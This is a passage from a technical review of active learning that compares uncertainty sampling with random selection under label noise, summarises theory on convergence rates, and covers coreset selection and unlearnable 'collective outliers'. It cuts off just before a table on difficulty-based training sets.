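Uy tested both mechanisms on three public two-class datasets: 569 breast tumours, 1,372 banknotes, and 19,020 events from the MAGIC telescope, which are either gamma rays or background. Uy split each dataset at random 100 times, holding back a fifth of the data for testing. In every split, uncertainty sampling and random sampling started from the same 20 labels and added five at a time until they had 120. The classifier was logistic regression, which Uy retuned at each number of labels using only the labels collected so far.

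Uy corrupted the purchased labels at average rates from 2.5% to 30%, either uniformly or according to difficulty. To measure difficulty, Uy trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on correct labels and used it to predict a probability p for each example outside its training data. The difficulty is d = 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 0 when the forest is certain and 1 when it gives even odds. When errors depend on difficulty, the probability of a wrong label is q = ρ + γ(d − d̄), where ρ is the average error rate and d̄ is the average difficulty. Uy set the slope γ to 90% of the largest value that keeps every q between 0 and 0.45.

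The cap of 0.45 affects how to interpret the results. If the average difficulty is 0.2 and the average error rate is 10%, the simulated annotator mislabels 2% of the easiest examples and 42% of the hardest. At an average error rate of 30%, it mislabels 27% and 44%, so the noise is close to uniform.

The table shows results in percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The gain is uncertainty sampling's balanced accuracy minus random sampling's, averaged over all budgets from 20 to 120.

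| Dataset | Gain with clean labels (95% interval) | Extra loss of gain under difficulty-dependent noise | Effect of location at equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 1.77 (1.47 to 2.11) | 0.84 to 1.26 at rates from 2.5% to 20% | None detected |
| Banknote | 1.45 (1.28 to 1.64) | None detected | None detected |
| MAGIC | 1.09 (0.44 to 1.70) | None detected | Errors on hard examples did less harm at 10% and 15% |

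With clean labels, uncertainty sampling performed best on all three datasets. Difficulty-dependent noise reduced its lead more than uniform noise did only on Breast Cancer, and the evidence for this weakened at 25% and 30% noise, roughly where the cap makes the two kinds of noise hard to tell apart. The average gain never fell below zero on any dataset, even at 30% noise. This is reassuring about noise in general, but less so about annotators who make mistakes mainly on hard cases.

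To test whether it matters which examples are mislabeled, Uy recorded what fraction of the labels acquired by uncertainty sampling were wrong under difficulty-dependent noise. Uy then reran the sampling with uniform noise set to give the same fraction on average, and compared the classifiers at 120 labels. No dataset reliably showed the expected result, that errors concentrated on hard examples do more damage. On MAGIC, they did less damage than uniform errors, by 1.38 points at a source noise rate of 10% and 1.89 points at 15%.

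This is good evidence against a large, general location penalty, but a modest one could have gone undetected. Uy matched exposure only on average and only at the final budget. The forest's boundary may also lie some distance from logistic regression's, so the "hard" examples may not always have been the ones nearest the classifier's own boundary.

The starting labels also limit what the result shows. All 20 were correct, and Uy drew them at random within each class, with at least three from each. They made up a sixth of the final training set, which diluted the errors. At a uniform rate of 30%, about 30 of the 100 added labels are wrong, or 25% of all 120. In a longer run on Breast Cancer with clean labels, the gain peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels, when the random starting set still made up more than half of the training data. The classifier therefore always trained on a mixture of random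 and uncertain cases, as it would if a developer reserved part of the labeling budget for random examples.

### Better accuracy, worse detection

Balanced accuracy measures a classifier's performance at a single cutoff. Astronomers using MAGIC would probably want a stricter cutoff, because mistaking background for a gamma ray is a worse error for them than missing a gamma ray. The dataset's documentation lists false-alarm rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% as relevant. Uy also measured the share of gamma rays that each classifier detected at those rates, using clean labels and a budget of 120.

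| Measure on MAGIC | Uncertainty sampling minus random sampling, in points |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | +1.12 |
| Gamma rays detected at 1% false alarms | −3.20 |
| Gamma rays detected at 2% false alarms | −5.19 |
| Gamma rays detected at 5% false alarms | −8.31 |
| Gamma rays detected at 10% false alarms | −9.23 |

Random sampling was the better choice for the telescope's likely use, even though every label was correct. This is plausibly because labels near the 50% line help to place that line but are of little use for ranking events far from it. A strict cutoff falls among events that the classifier already rates as likely gamma rays, where uncertainty sampling requests few labels. Uy didn't test this explanation. Still, the reversal shows that leaving out typical examples can do harm that a single accuracy figure misses.

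### Labellers who always fail on hard cases

Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, found less favourable results. They simulated labellers whose accuracy, a, ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. The noise in a label depended on a and on e, the current model's entropy for the example. Under their milder rule, the noise is e(1 − a). A label is wrong whenever the noise reaches 0.2 and right otherwise, so a labeller who mislabels an example does so every time.

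With two classes, entropy peaks at 0.69, so a labeller with an accuracy below about 0.71 mislabels every example to which the model gives even odds. Nearly half of the labellers are less accurate than that. Once the model gives one class a probability above about 86%, even the worst labeller is always right. Under the harsher rule, a labeller needs an accuracy of about 0.875 to label even-odds examples correctly, so about five labellers in six mislabel them.

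The table compares random sampling with entropy sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling, when each example goes to a randomly chosen labeller. The scores are F1, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Random, milder rule | Entropy, milder rule | Random, harsher rule | Entropy, harsher rule |
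|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.205 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| Sonar | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.230 | 0.143 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

In Ahadi and colleagues' tables, random sampling won on every dataset except Ionosphere under both rules and Covertype under the harsher one, though they write that it won on all of them. Most of the gaps under the milder rule are small. Still, entropy sampling lost the advantage it usually has with clean labels, and on Spambase and heart disease it did clearly worse than random sampling.

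Wrong labels seem to be the main cause. Ahadi and colleagues tested their own method, which sends the most uncertain examples to the most accurate labellers and skips any pairing of example and labeller whose expected noise exceeds 0.2. Because the same threshold determines whether a label is wrong, nearly all the labels the method collects should be right. It scored 0.778 on heart disease and 0.949 on Spambase under the milder rule. Uncertain examples made good training data when their labels were correct, although the method also skipped the examples that no available labeller would get right.

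The biggest difference from Uy's experiment is how often the worst labels can be wrong. Uy's cap kept every label more likely right than wrong, so enough of them would still reveal the true class. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that with c classes and uniform noise, the best classifier stays the same until a fraction (c − 1)/c of the labels is wrong, which is one half for two classes. Under the harsher rule, far more than half of the labels on the most uncertain examples are wrong, so the classifier learns the wrong answer there, and buying more labels from the same people makes it more confident in that answer.

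Ahadi and colleagues also tied the errors to the current model's uncertainty, whereas Uy fixed the difficulty of each example in advance. Their rule makes labellers make errors on exactly the examples that entropy sampling requests. The formula for their budgets also implies that their classifiers started with only six labels, compared with Uy's 20.

Their test with crowd workers supports this reading. It used 700 music clips in ten genres, which 44 people had labelled with an average accuracy of 73%. Errors were probabilistic, and asking about uncertain examples again helped, with entropy sampling scoring 0.671 and random sampling 0.650. However, the workers had labelled only 9.6% of the possible worker–clip pairs, so Ahadi and colleagues simulated most of the answers using a noise model fitted to the workers' behaviour.

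### Mistakes on typical examples

Labeling errors near the boundary may even do less harm than errors far from it. Oyen and colleagues trained small neural networks on artificial points in up to ten classes and varied where the wrong labels fell. Wrong labels concentrated far from the true boundaries did the most damage, and accuracy dropped substantially even with 10% or 20% of labels wrong. A cluster of wrong labels deep inside a class can create a false boundary, while wrong labels near a true boundary mostly blur it. This may also explain why, on MAGIC, errors on hard examples did less harm than uniform errors. But the training points were drawn at random, so the experiment leaves out the feedback that occurs when a model trained on a wrong label selects the next examples to be labeled.

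Mistakes on typical examples matter most when there are very few labels. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) studies budgets of a few labels per class, where uncertainty sampling can do worse than random selection. It builds mainly on ProbCover, which picks the example with the most neighbours within a set distance, counts those neighbours as covered, and moves on. If the annotator mislabels the chosen example, the wrong label represents its whole neighbourhood, and ProbCover does not try to cover that neighbourhood again.

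Shafir and colleagues added a check after each small batch. A simple classifier flags labels that look wrong, and the method treats the neighbourhoods of those examples as uncovered, so it can choose another example from the same area. It doesn't send the flagged example back, because the researchers expect the same annotator to repeat the mistake. They tested uniform noise at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, and noise based on the classes a network tends to confuse. They also used two datasets with real errors. In CIFAR-100N, 40.2% of the human labels are wrong. In Clothing1M, whose labels come from shopping sites, about 38% are wrong.

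The check improved on ProbCover in most tests with artificial noise, including tests in which a perfect filter removed the wrong labels before training, so the gain came partly from choosing better examples. With human errors, the basic check helped less, and a version that returned less readily to error-prone areas did slightly better. Returning to an area helps if the first error was due to chance, but if the whole area is confusing, the next label is likely to be wrong too.

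To show that human errors cluster, Shafir and colleagues used each image's 20 nearest neighbours to predict whether its CIFAR-100N label was wrong. They got about 65% right and compared this with about 50% for evenly spread errors. The evidence is weaker than this comparison suggests, because nearly 60% of the labels are correct, so always guessing "correct" would score about 60%. They also tested the predictor on the same images they used to build it. Some clustering seems likely, but this test can't show how strong it is.

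These experiments don't directly contradict Uy's. Shafir and colleagues filtered out suspect labels before most of their training runs and used methods that favour typical examples, so they did not measure what noise does to uncertainty sampling. On Clothing1M, they had to supply the error rate to the filter, and training worked better when they kept the suspect labels.

### How noise near the boundary limits the gain

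Theory explains why the exact pattern of errors matters so much. Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, consider points on a line from 0 to 1, with an unknown boundary at θ. Let η(x) be the probability that a point at x is labeled 1. They assume that near the boundary, |η(x) − ½| shrinks in proportion to |x − θ|^(κ−1), so κ determines how quickly the chance of either label approaches 50% as x approaches θ.

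If κ = 1, the probability jumps at the boundary, for example from 30% to 70%. This happens when the classes separate cleanly and the annotator errs 30% of the time everywhere. If κ = 2, the probability passes through 50% in a straight slope. Castro and Nowak consider this the most likely case in practice, because small measurement errors turn a jump into a slope. If κ is above 2, the curve flattens at the boundary, and labels there carry almost no information.

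A rough calculation gives the best possible rates for κ above 1. At a distance t from the boundary, the correct label is more likely than the wrong one by about t^(κ−1), and detecting a difference that small takes about 1/t^(2κ−2) labels. An active learner can use all n labels at that distance, so it can locate the boundary to within about n^(−1/(2κ−2)). With random sampling, only about nt labels fall that close, so the boundary can be located only to within about n^(−1/(2κ−1)). Misplacing the boundary by t adds about t^κ to the error rate, because the affected strip has width t and each wrong decision in it raises the chance of error there by only about t^(κ−1).

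The excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible rule) therefore falls as n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with active learning and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with random sampling. Castro and Nowak prove that no method can beat these rates, and they give an active learning method that comes within a logarithmic factor of the active rate.

| κ | Excess error, active | Excess error, random | Labels needed to cut it tenfold, active | Labels needed to cut it tenfold, random |
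|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls exponentially | n^(−1) | a fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| 2 | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/5) | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| 10 | n^(−0.56) | n^(−0.53) | 63 times as many | 79 times as many |

Uniform noise below 50% slows active learning but leaves its exponential rate intact when the classes separate cleanly. Noise that rises to 50% at the boundary eliminates the exponential rate, even if the average error rate is much lower. The experiments fit this pattern. Uy's cap left a little information in every label, while the rules of Ahadi and colleagues often left none or made the labels misleading, which is worse than any noise this theory covers.

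Simple halving search is not enough to reach these rates, because it trusts every label and cannot recover from a wrong one. Castro and Nowak instead build on a method that keeps a probability for every possible position. If the annotator errs 30% of the time, a label at the midpoint shifts the odds to 70:30 in favour of one half. The next query is the point that splits the updated probability equally, so later answers can correct an early mistake.

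Their method requires knowing how noisy the labels are near the boundary, and *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning* (2017) points out that people rarely know this. The advantage of active learning also shrinks when the boundary is complicated. In several dimensions, the rates become n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−2)) for active learning and n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−1)) for random sampling, where ρ is the number of dimensions minus one, divided by the smoothness of the boundary. With κ = 2 and ρ = 10, the exponents are almost the same, at −0.167 for active learning and −0.154 for random sampling.

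Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, prove a more encouraging result for a broad range of classifiers. Under all but the extreme cases of a similar noise condition, the best active method always needs fewer labels than random sampling once the target error is low enough. Their method collects several labels for the same point but limits how many it uses on points whose labels are nearly random. Ordinary uncertainty sampling has no such limit, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

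### The cost of asking again

Asking several people to label each uncertain example and taking the majority label reduces label errors. If each person errs 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong when two or all three of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%. For a majority of five, the probability is 16.3%.

These improvements are expensive. The table shows what a budget of 120 labels buys at this error rate.

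| Labels per example | Examples labelled | Error rate | Wrong final labels | Right final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 30% | 36 | 84 |
| 3 | 40 | 21.6% | about 9 | about 31 |
| 5 | 24 | 16.3% | about 4 | about 20 |

Asking a third person only when the first two disagree saves some labels. They disagree 42% of the time, so each example needs 2.42 labels on average, and the budget covers about 50 examples instead of 40 at the same error rate.

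The number of labels needed per example rises steeply as people get closer to guessing. To get the majority's error rate down to about 5%, three labels are more than enough if each person errs 10% of the time. At 30%, it takes 15 labels, and at 45%, about 270. The examples closest to the boundary therefore need the most labels to be reliable, and a slightly less uncertain example can be a better choice.

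In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) similarly conclude that relabelling selected examples is generally better than relabelling all of them. They select examples by combining several measures of uncertainty. Labelling every example several times can still be worthwhile when obtaining and preparing new examples also costs money.

Repeated labeling can fail completely when people make the same mistakes. If everyone mislabels the same 30% of examples, the majority label is wrong on 30% of examples no matter how many people vote. The human labels in CIFAR-10N suggest that errors overlap. At least one of three annotators was wrong on 40% of the images. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the majority would have been wrong on less than 7% of the images, but it was wrong on 9%.

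Ahadi and colleagues found that having several people vote on the label of each uncertain example can help or hurt. On Spambase, one method had all 17 labellers vote on 16 uncertain emails per round, while ordinary entropy sampling collected one label each for 258. Under the milder rule, voting scored 0.923 and single labels 0.879, although voting covered far fewer emails. Under the harsher rule, most labellers were wrong about the most uncertain emails, so voting gave those emails the wrong labels and scored 0.087, compared with 0.143 for single labels.

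When labellers tend to make the same mistakes, a more accurate labeller helps more than another vote. In *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015) show that using a cheap labeller alongside an expert saves expert labels if the two agree on a constant fraction of the examples near the boundary. A cheap labeller who is reliable only on typical examples may save little, because active learning mostly requires labels for atypical ones.

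## Why can hard examples alone fail even when their labels are right?

In Horváth and colleagues' test, training on the hardest quarter of CIFAR-100 gave far worse results than training on a random quarter, even without added label noise. A training set of hard examples can fail with correct labels because the selection misses a whole group of examples, leaves out the crowded regions where most test examples lie, or includes too many examples that the model can't learn.

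### A group the learner never asks about

Uncertainty sampling can settle on a classifier worse than the best one available and stay there no matter how many labels are collected. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) show this in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, using points on a line and no label errors. The classifier is a threshold that labels every point to its left "minus" and every point to its right "plus". The table lists the groups of points from left to right, with the share of all points that each of two thresholds misclassifies.

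| Group | Share of points | Correct label | Errors, threshold in the middle of the centre group | Errors, threshold just left of the missed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | minus | 0 | 0 |
| Missed group | 5% | plus | 5% | 0 |
| Centre group, left half | 2.5% | minus | 0 | 2.5% |
| Centre group, right half | 2.5% | plus | 0 | 0 |
| Far right | 45% | plus | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

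The two large groups hold 90% of the points, so a small random starting sample often contains only points from those groups. The learner then places its threshold about halfway between them, in the centre group, and queries the label of the nearest point. That point and all later queries are in the centre group too. The learner finds exactly where the centre group changes from minus to plus, but its error rate is 5%, twice that of the better threshold. It never queries the missed group because it classifies those points as minus with high confidence.

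A random start of ten labels misses the group 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a start of 45 labels misses it 10% of the time. Random labels added later may not help. If the learner alternates between random points and the points nearest its threshold after an unlucky start, until it has 1,000 labels of each kind, about 50 of the random labels fall in the missed group. The threshold in the centre gets about 50 of the 2,000 labels wrong. The better threshold gets about 525 wrong, because about 25 of the random labels and 500 of the near-threshold labels are minus labels from the centre group. The learner therefore keeps the threshold in the centre. If it had collected the random labels first, it would have started with the better threshold and kept it.

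One correction is to weight each label inversely to its chance of selection, as gradient-norm sampling does. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford use this weighting in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* to remove the bias. The weighted error of each threshold then estimates its true error, 5% or 2.5%, whatever the mix of labels. This works only if every point has some chance of selection, and a learner that always picks the point nearest the threshold gives the missed group no chance.

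The labels on randomly chosen examples are outweighed only because a single threshold can't fit all the groups. A more flexible classifier could fit both the missed group and the centre group, so a few of these labels might be enough to correct it. It would still need them, because nothing else would reveal the missed group.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a learner that avoids this failure by keeping every threshold that is still plausible instead of choosing one. It queries any point that those thresholds classify differently. If the first labels come only from the two large groups, every threshold between those groups is still plausible, so the missed group is among the points the learner may query. Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy is to cluster the unlabelled points first, sample at random within the clusters, and move on from a cluster once its labels are nearly all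 the same.

The example proves that the failure can happen, but not that it is common. Dasgupta and Hsu expect it to be worse in many dimensions, because there are more places where a small group of examples could be missed.

### Leaving out the crowded regions

Data pruning can create a larger gap than this because it removes typical examples first. In *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of network for the same number of steps on different subsets of CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Training on the full dataset gave 95.2%. Hard images have a low AUM, so the AUM row shows the results of keeping the images with the lowest values.

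| Images kept | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Highest forgetting counts | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Lowest AUM | 95.1 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 57.8 | 28.1 |
| Highest EL2N | 95.4 | 94.6 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 22.3 |
| Highest entropy | 94.4 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 66.5 |

Training on half of the dataset, chosen by forgetting counts or AUM, worked as well as training on all of it, but training on a tenth chosen the same way worked far worse than training on a random tenth. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain a fall this steep. Even if the 500 or so images that Paul and colleagues found best to leave out were all mislabelled, they would make up only a tenth of the 5,000 images kept. A classifier that Horváth and colleagues trained on a random quarter of CIFAR-10 still reached 62.3% accuracy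 with 40% of the labels in that quarter wrong.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this failure to lost coverage. They measure coverage by placing a ball of radius r around every kept example and finding the fraction p of the data source that falls inside at least one ball. They call the kept set a "p-partial r-cover" of the source. A larger radius covers more, so each kept set has a curve showing the radius required for each p. The area under this curve equals the average distance from a new example to the nearest kept one. For example, if five test examples lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 from their nearest kept examples, a radius of 0.3 covers 60% of them, a radius of 1.0 covers all of them, and the area under the curve is the average distance, 0.4.

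Zheng and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 test images in place of the true source, which is unknown. They measured distances between the outputs of a late layer in a network trained on the full dataset, because distances between raw pixels mean little. They left the test images that this network misclassified out of the curves, since some lay very far from everything else.

Distance should matter because a network that is right about one image is probably right about very similar ones. Zheng and colleagues extend an earlier bound based on this idea. The bound assumes that the network has zero loss on every kept example and that the loss never exceeds some maximum L. It also assumes that, as one moves away from an example, the loss changes by at most λ₁ per unit of distance and the probability of each class by at most λ₂. With C classes, the expected loss on an example at distance d from its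 nearest kept neighbour is then at most (λ₁ + λ₂LC)d.

Their theorem concludes that, with a probability that can't exceed p, the average loss over the whole training set is at most (λ₁ + λ₂LC)r plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof has a gap because it bounds the loss on an example that a ball covers, then applies that bound to an average that includes uncovered examples. Averaging the argument over all examples avoids the gap and gives a simpler result: under the same assumptions, the expected loss is at most (λ₁ + λ₂LC) times the average distance to the nearest kept example.

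This bound explains why a small set should include typical examples. Most new examples fall in the crowded regions, so those regions contribute most to the average distance. But nobody knows the two rates for a real network, so the bound can't be used to predict accuracy. It also uses the same worst-case rate everywhere, although distance probably matters much less in the middle of a class, where the label rarely changes, than near a boundary.

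The distances on CIFAR-10 broadly fit this account. With 30% of the images removed, the average distance was 0.496 for a random subset and 0.492 for the subset with the highest forgetting counts. With 90% removed, it was 0.589 for random selection, 0.631 for forgetting counts and 0.646 for AUM. Hard subsets therefore began to cover the data worse than random ones at roughly the pruning rates where their accuracy collapsed.

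### Putting the crowded regions back

If lost coverage causes the collapse, restoring typical examples should undo it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a method they call coverage-centric coreset selection, which works with any difficulty score:

1. Remove a chosen share of the dataset, starting with the very hardest examples.
2. Divide the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width.
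3. Split the budget equally among the bands and draw examples at random within each.
4. If a band has fewer examples than its share, take them all and divide what is left of the budget among the other bands.

Suppose 1,000 examples remain after the first step, in three difficulty bands, and the budget is 60 examples. Each band's share is 20, but the hardest band contains only 10 examples, so the other two bands split the remaining 50 in the budget.

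| Band | Examples | Kept, hardest first | Kept at random, on average | Kept with equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Middle | 100 | 50 | 6 | 25 |
| Easiest | 890 | 0 | 53.4 | 25 |

The bands keep many more hard examples than random selection does, but still include easy ones. With forgetting counts as the score and 90% of the CIFAR-10 images removed, the method reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 34.0% when only the images with the highest counts were kept and 79.0% for random selection. A larger network trained on the same subsets got almost identical results (85.7%, 35.2% and 78.9%), so the gain did not depend on training the same network that produced the scores.

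The method also beat random selection on every other dataset Zheng and colleagues tried. The next table gives accuracy in percent after removing 90% of each dataset, with AUM as the score. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figures come from single runs.

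| Dataset | Random | Lowest AUM | Cut-off and bands, using AUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.0 | 28.1 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8 | 8.8 | 55.0 |
| SVHN | 89.6 | 52.6 | 92.3 |
| CINIC-10 | 77.3 | 18.6 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet | 52.3 | 9.9 | 57.4 |

The method changes two things at once, so Zheng and colleagues also tested them separately on CIFAR-10, using forgetting counts.

| Rule | 50% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
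|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.4 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Keep the hardest | 95.3 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Bands, no cut-off | 95.1 | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| Keep the easiest | 88.5 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Cut-off and bands | 95.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

With 90% of the images removed, using bands recovered 25 points and adding the cut-off recovered another 26. Bands without a cut-off were still much worse than random selection. Even keeping only the easiest images was slightly better than random selection at that pruning rate, though it was the worst choice in the table when half of the images were kept. The number of bands made little difference as long as there were many.

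The best cut-off, meaning the share of the dataset discarded as too hard, grew as the subset shrank. On CIFAR-10 it was zero with half of the images removed, 10% with 80% removed, and 30% with 90% removed. On CIFAR-100 it reached 50%. Label errors can't be the main reason for such large cut-offs, because a 30% cut-off discards 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, nearly all of which must have correct labels. Most of these images were useful when the subset had 25,000 images but became harmful when it had only 5,000.

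Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the cut-off: it removes mislabelled examples, and it moves more of the budget into crowded regions. The cut-off may also help because a network trained on only 5,000 images can't learn from the hardest ones, even when typical images are included. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

It does show that average distance is an incomplete measure of what a small training set needs.

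| Images kept from CIFAR-10 | Number | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest forgetting counts | 10,000 | 0.580 | 62.7% |
| Random | 5,000 | 0.589 | 79.0% |
| Cut-off and bands | 5,000 | 0.592 | 85.7% |
| Highest forgetting counts | 5,000 | 0.631 | 34.0% |

Training on the 10,000 hardest images gave accuracy 16 points lower than training on 5,000 random ones, even though the hardest images covered the test images slightly better. The subset chosen with a cut-off and bands covered the data no better than the random one, but its accuracy was almost 7 points higher. Coverage can therefore explain some of the collapse with the hardest images, but not the second subset's advantage over random selection.

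Part of the trouble may be that the distance measure doesn't account for class. A typical cat could lie close to a kept image of a dog that looks like a cat, so the nearest label would be misleading. A set of hard examples probably contains many such images, because looking like another class is one thing that makes an image hard.

Favouring hard images less strongly did much less damage. Zheng and colleagues drew images at random, with probabilities that rose gradually as AUM fell. By their formula, an image with an AUM of zero was 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the easiest image. With 90% of the images removed, this gave 77.7% accuracy, close to the 79.0% from random selection and far above the 28.1% from keeping only the images with the lowest AUM. Keeping a reasonable share of typical images prevented the collapse, but favouring hard images this way brought no benefit over random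 selection.

Selection rules that never use labels can fail in the same way, which is better evidence that the failure doesn't require wrong labels. *Model-agnostic Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (Mehra, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results for a rule that clusters images by appearance and keeps the most unusual ones, those farthest from the cluster centres. With 90% of the training images removed, this rule gave 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 79.1% for random selection, and 30.6% on ImageNet, against 52.3%.

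Mehra and colleagues' method combines Zheng and colleagues' cut-off and bands with a new difficulty score. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, and a small classifier learns to predict an image's class from how well the image matches those attributes. An image is hard if this classifier gives its label a low margin on average. With 90% of the images removed, the selected subsets beat random ones by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, 7.1 on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 on ImageNet. A version that guesses the labels instead of using real ones also beat random selection on all three. The benefit of spreading the budget therefore doesn't depend on Zheng and colleagues' particular scores.

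### Groups of examples the model cannot learn

The selected examples can cover the data well and still not improve the model. Dasgupta and Hsu describe a simple case with two clusters, each holding half of the data. In cluster A, 5% of the points belong to the minority class, and dividing the cluster further would separate them from the rest. In cluster B, the classes are evenly mixed, and further division doesn't help. A learner that samples each cluster in proportion to its error rate requests ten times as many labels in B as in A. Since only labels in A can improve the classifier, this learner would do worse than one that samples at random.

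Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found something similar in visual question answering, where a model receives a photograph and a question about it and chooses an answer from a fixed list. They compared eight selection methods on five models and four datasets. The methods included random selection, uncertainty sampling, one that picks examples on which slightly altered copies of a model disagree, and several that pick examples unlike those already labelled. The two large datasets were VQA-2, with about 400,000 questions, and GQA, with about 900,000. The other two were small sets of questions about sports and food, each with only 20 possible answers, which ruled out a long answer list as the cause.

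No method reliably beat random selection, and some did worse. This held for random starting sets ranging from 5% to 50% of the available questions. When the models started with half of VQA-2 labelled, labelling the other half improved accuracy by only 2 points, which suggested that the questions themselves were the problem.

Karamcheti and colleagues then trained a model on the full dataset and recorded the average probability it gave to each correct answer, as Swayamdipta and colleagues had done for text. They called a question "impossible" if this average was below 0.25. In their datasets, 25% to 30% of the questions had both a low average and little variation, which means the model never learned them. The active learning methods selected a large proportion of the impossible questions early, and turned to easier ones only as the impossible ones ran out. Random selection chose questions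 of every difficulty in proportion to their share of the dataset from the start.

Label errors were too rare to explain why so many questions were hard to learn. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 of these questions from each large dataset, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some VQA-2 questions required reading text, such as "What is the first word on the black car?", and others required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a blanket. Some GQA questions had several reasonable answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things, and others needed several steps of reasoning. Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers because their members differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another.

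Uncertainty sampling selects these questions because the model has low confidence in its answers to them. Methods that select for variety choose them because they look unlike the questions the model has handled. Labeling them doesn't remove the uncertainty, and the methods keep selecting more questions like them.

To test whether these questions caused the failure, Karamcheti and colleagues removed some of the pool and ran active learning again. They scored each question by multiplying the average probability of its correct answer by the variation in that probability, then removed the lowest-scoring questions. After they removed half of the pool, active learning needed between a third and half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing 25% helped less, and removing 10% helped least.

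This is good evidence that the contents of the pool caused the failure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the unlearnable questions. If they made up at most 30% of the pool, at least two-fifths of the removed half were other questions. The product is also low for very easy questions, since their probabilities barely vary. A question with an average of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores about 0.01, while an ambiguous one with 0.5 and 0.25 scores 0.125. The remaining pool probably contained fewer unlearnable and very easy questions, so active learning was at less of a disadvantage when it concentrated on the uncertain ones. Because the ranking needs labels for the whole pool, it can help diagnose the failure but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

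Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, tested logistic regression on 21 datasets and found a strong correlation between higher final error and smaller label savings from uncertainty sampling. They also prove that, for a variant of the method, the long-run saving is within a constant factor of one divided by the final error rate. If the constant were the same, a task with a final error rate of 40% would offer about an eighth of the saving of a task with 5%. A dataset in which a quarter of the questions are unlearnable must have a high error rate, so we should expect poor results from uncertainty sampling there.

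### Retests on text and newer models

Which examples are unlearnable depends on the model, and the models that Karamcheti and colleagues used date from 2019 or earlier. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) repeated the test on text with RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*. The task, as in MNLI, was a three-way judgement about sentence pairs. The pool held 60,000 pairs drawn equally from SNLI; ANLI, which is deliberately difficult; and WANLI, which people and a language model wrote together. Active learning started with 500 labels and ended with 4,000.

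Again no method consistently beat random selection. Snijders and colleagues then removed the quarter of the pool with the lowest products, as Karamcheti and colleagues had done. The table shows an entropy-based method's lead over random selection, in percentage points, before and after the removal. The pool contained no MNLI examples.

| Test set | Full pool | After removing a quarter |
|---|---|---|
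| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 |

The changes all go in the expected direction, but most are no larger than the variation between the five runs. This is weaker support than the two- to threefold saving in visual question answering, though Snijders and colleagues removed only a quarter of the pool, and a strong pretrained model may leave less room for improvement. The uncertainty-based methods also selected examples in a different order, starting with easy pairs and moving on to hard and impossible ones later, perhaps because a model trained on 500 examples can't yet tell which pairs are hard.

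They got a much larger effect when they chose the training pairs directly by difficulty, without active learning. They called a pair easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the average probability of its correct label, with boundaries at 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The table shows accuracy in percent. Each training set had 4,000 pairs, split equally among the groups named.
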